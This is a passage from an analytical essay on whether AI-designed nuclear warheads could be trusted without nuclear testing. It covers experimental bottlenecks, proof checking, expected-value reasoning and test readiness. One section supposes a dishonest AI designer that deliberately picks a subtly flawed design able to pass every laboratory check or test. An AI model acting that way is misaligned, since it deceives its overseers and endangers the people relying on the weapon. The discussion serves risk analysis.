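More AI researchers would not remove the delay either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated*, points out that two research teams doing the same work achieve little more than one. Experiments must also run in sequence when scientists need the result of each to plan the next. Ten such experiments that take a year each would take ten years, even with a million AI scientists, unless they find a shorter route. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost nobody tries to estimate how long an advanced AI system would take to develop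 a particular technology, or what resources it would need.

Computing power also limits what physicists can simulate. They have known the basic equation for electrons in a solid for about a century, but they can solve it exactly only for very small systems. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Describing those electrons on a coarse grid of ten points in each of three directions takes 10³ˣ²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. One popular method is fast, but its estimates of a basic electrical property of semiconductors are often only half the true value.

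A superhuman physicist might find much better approximations, and nobody has proved how good they can get. But the physicist would need measurements to learn where a new approximation fails. The weapons laboratories already avoid some of the need for approximations by measuring the properties of materials directly.

Even a perfect theory of a material doesn't reveal what is in a particular piece of it. NIF's capsules contained impurities, the W47's safety device corroded, and Fogbank proved hard to make again. Someone has to examine the finished parts to find such faults.

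*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a forum post about molecular machines, argues that nobody can design a completely new kind of machine without experiments, because some of the unknowns are about how the physical world works. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that every new design needs a full test. Gas-gun shots and subcritical experiments can supply missing material properties, and inspectors can find many manufacturing faults. A nuclear test is most valuable for the unknowns that remain, and a superhuman designer would try to choose a design with as few of those as possible.

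### Why a proof is easier to trust

AI systems have already produced mathematics that people can accept without trusting the AI. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof was checked by a computer program that rejects a proof if any step breaks its fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the agents were honest or whether anyone can follow their reasoning. People only have to make sure that the statement the program checked is the one they meant.

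A proof about equations does not show that they describe the real world. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before that happens. Similarly, a computer might prove that a warhead works according to the equations in a weapons code. That would be verification, and scientists would still have to validate the equations by comparing them with measurements.

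Mathematics also involves little waiting. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, notes that a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. He guesses that intelligence and routine mathematical labour account for 90 per cent of what holds the field back, and that AI could make progress about ten times faster. Ten is the limit because, even if AI did that 90 per cent instantly, the remaining tenth would take as long as before. If thinking took half the time in a weapons programme, and experiments and production took the rest, instant thinking would only halve the schedule.

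*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, concludes from the history of AI that deep learning will solve any challenge for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. The laboratories can measure how well a warhead design scores in a code, but only a nuclear test measures how well it works. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at producing designs that score well in the code without anyone knowing how well they would work.

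Pruet and colleagues also quote a warning from the AI researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science by improving the predictions of incorrect theories, because researchers would then keep those theories longer. The weapons laboratories took decades to correct a theory of this kind. An AI system that tuned the old codes to fit the test record perfectly could have hidden the missing energy instead of explaining it.

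Medicine is a more useful comparison than mathematics, because regulators require trials no matter how a company found its drug. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose in a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years. The comparison somewhat overstates the need to test warheads, since patients differ from one another far more than warheads of the same type do. But warhead designers, unlike drug companies, cannot run the decisive test.

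### Judging a design that people cannot follow

If an AI system proposes a warhead and gives it a 95 per cent chance of working, the laboratory directors have to decide whether to believe the number. They could ask for an explanation, but they might not be able to follow it, and a persuasive explanation can be wrong.

They could instead have the AI system predict the instrument readings before each permitted experiment, then compare its predictions with the results. Ten correct predictions out of ten would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it gets at least 74 per cent of such predictions right. This would be evidence about implosions and materials, but not about the growth of the chain reaction.

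Old nuclear tests could provide a harder check, because an AI system, unlike the developers of today's codes, need not know the results in advance. A laboratory could train an AI system without the records of some classified tests, recalibrate the codes without them too, and ask the system to predict the results. The tests that failed would be the most informative, but the W80's failure in the cold is a poor choice because Miller and colleagues described it in a public report, which a commercial model may well have been trained on. Less famous failures would be better. If the AI system predicted most of them, and did not also predict failures for the tests that succeeded, it would deserve more trust than any code has earned since 1992. But its record would cover only the kinds of devices that people had designed.

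All of this assumes that the AI system is honest. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that a highly capable AI system might act against its developers' intentions. Ordinary quality checks offer much less protection in that case. For example, a million designs might pass every check the laboratory has, with 100 of them containing a flaw that the checks miss. An honest system that doesn't know about the flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a flawed design, but a dishonest system that knows about it could choose one on purpose.

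A nuclear test also gives less protection against dishonesty than against honest mistakes. A dishonest designer could choose a flaw that a test would miss, such as one that appears only in the cold or after ten years in storage. The laboratories could reduce this risk by having people propose the designs and using AI only to look for faults, but they would lose much of the benefit of a superhuman designer.

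Williams insists that people stay accountable, which settles who is responsible if the weapon fails but does not help that person judge the design. Someone who approves a warhead without understanding it relies on the AI system's record and the quality of the checks, much as a president who is not a physicist relies on the laboratory directors. The directors, though, can trace their warheads to designs that worked in nuclear tests.

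### Who has to believe in the weapon

Several groups have to trust a warhead before it can be fielded. The laboratory directors have to certify it, Strategic Command has to plan around it, and Congress has to pay for it. Mitre told the Senate that AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage. He also noted that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

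The political scientist James Fearon explains part of the reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even a brilliant idea for a weapon needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. Any of them can cause delay, and doubts about whether the weapon works give them a reason to do so.

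An adversary's opinion matters too, because a weapon deters only if the adversary thinks it probably works. A nuclear test would be very persuasive evidence that it does. Without a test, a government could publish its other evidence, but that would give away secrets, and rivals might suspect a bluff.

Rivals could also overestimate an untested weapon. Mitre warned that perceived capabilities could matter as much as real ones, and that misjudging them could lead to a pre-emptive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard it as dangerous in itself for countries to expect that the first to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming advantage. An untested weapon could then leave its owner worse off by failing when needed or by provoking an attack that a well-understood weapon would not have.

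Fearon doubts that AI could make a surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces reliable, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack has 1,000 independent steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Planners would need thousands of trials of each step to know which per-step rate was right. According to Fearon, AI might improve the simulations, but it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or "in fact highly misleading".

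*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) points out that even the best plan an AI system could find for a war would still be a gamble. It cites Germany's attack on France in 1940, which succeeded but could have ended in disaster if the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner. Warhead designers face a similar problem, but they can remove more of the risk than a general can, because a warhead has fewer critical steps than a war and no opponent is trying to deceive them.

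### When a 70 per cent chance is enough

A weapon with a 70 per cent chance of working may be plenty for deterrence. If an enemy would gain 10 from a war and lose 100 if the weapon worked, attacking makes sense only if the weapon's chance of working is below 10 per cent. A state planning to use the weapon in a surprise attack on enemy missiles needs a much higher chance than 70 per cent. If the doubt concerns the design, all the copies work or none do, so that state would have a 30 per cent chance of destroying nothing and then facing full retaliation.

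It also matters what the state would otherwise rely on. Suppose a new weapon is worth 100 to its owner if it works, and costs the owner 50 if it fails because nothing else can do the job. Fielding it untested is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55

If the state tests the design first and fields it only if it works, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70, minus whatever the state loses by testing and waiting. The test is worthwhile if that loss is below 15. If the state keeps a reliable older weapon that can do the same job, a failure may do almost no harm. Fielding the new weapon untested is then also worth about 70, and the test adds little.

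By this reasoning, the United States has little to gain from replacing its warheads with a design that has a 70 per cent chance of working, but it could more easily add such a weapon to its arsenal. A state with no nuclear weapons, or one that expects a war within months, might accept much worse odds. The United States was in a similar position in August 1945, with a war to end and barely enough uranium for one bomb, although its scientists were much more than 70 per cent confident in the design.

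None of this applies to safety, because a weapon that may explode in an accident endangers its owner's own people every day, whereas one that may fail endangers its owner mainly in war. The Pentagon put nuclear safety ahead of reliability for this reason, and no government would accept a 30 per cent chance that the safety features don't work.

The calculation also assumes the 70 per cent estimate is correct. If it comes from an AI system that has never predicted a design of this kind, the true chance could be 95 per cent or 30. At 30 per cent, fielding the weapon with no backup is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the state would be better off without the weapon.

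### How much time a test would add

The United States has aimed since 1993 to be able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, under current policy NNSA should be ready within 36 months to explode a warhead from the existing stockpile with limited instruments, provided the government can overcome legal obstacles. A new design would also have to be built before it could be tested. If it failed in a test with limited instruments, scientists might not learn why and would then need another test.

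A 2012 National Academies study found that safety and environmental rules cause more of the delay than technical work does. A president can waive many of these rules by declaring a national emergency, so the wait could be shorter in a crisis. But NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and relies on its other programmes to maintain the necessary skills and equipment.

At present, a test would not have to delay a new warhead much. The W93 will take about fifteen years to reach production, so a government that decided early enough to test could have the result before production began. If AI and faster manufacturing cut development to one year, a three-year wait for a test would quadruple the schedule. Faster development would therefore increase the temptation to skip the test, even if officials were no more certain that the design would work.

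Engineers can test most other weapons in days or weeks. In three days, a company flying a new drone ten times a day can get the 29 successes needed to show 90 per cent reliability. An AI designer could reduce the number of flights, but nobody would have a good reason to skip them all.

The first few tests are usually the most valuable. Suppose a design has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it always works. Otherwise it has a flaw and works one time in five.

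| Successful tests in a row | Chance that the design is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

The first successful test removes most of the doubt, and the third removes very little more. This is true only if the tests would expose the flaw, and three flights in warm weather would not expose a fault that appears only in the cold.

Some weapons resemble warheads because nobody can test them fully in peacetime, even if policy allows it. Engineers can fire a missile interceptor at practice targets, but they can't be sure which decoys an enemy would use. The enemy would also adapt, unlike the plutonium in a warhead. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and with simple nets. A long series of successful tests may therefore overstate how well such a weapon will work after its first few uses.

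Secrecy is another reason to test less. A missile flight or a large explosion can reveal a new weapon and give rivals time to prepare, whereas the owner of a cyber weapon can often try it in private on a copy of the target. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries possible inside a datacentre, with little for outsiders to observe. If so, a visible test might be rivals' first warning, and the owner would have a strong reason to avoid it.

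A state that wants to deter an adversary has less reason to hide its weapon, because the adversary cannot fear a weapon it doesn't know about. A state has the most reason to skip tests for secrecy when its weapon is meant for a surprise attack, which is also when a failure would harm it most.
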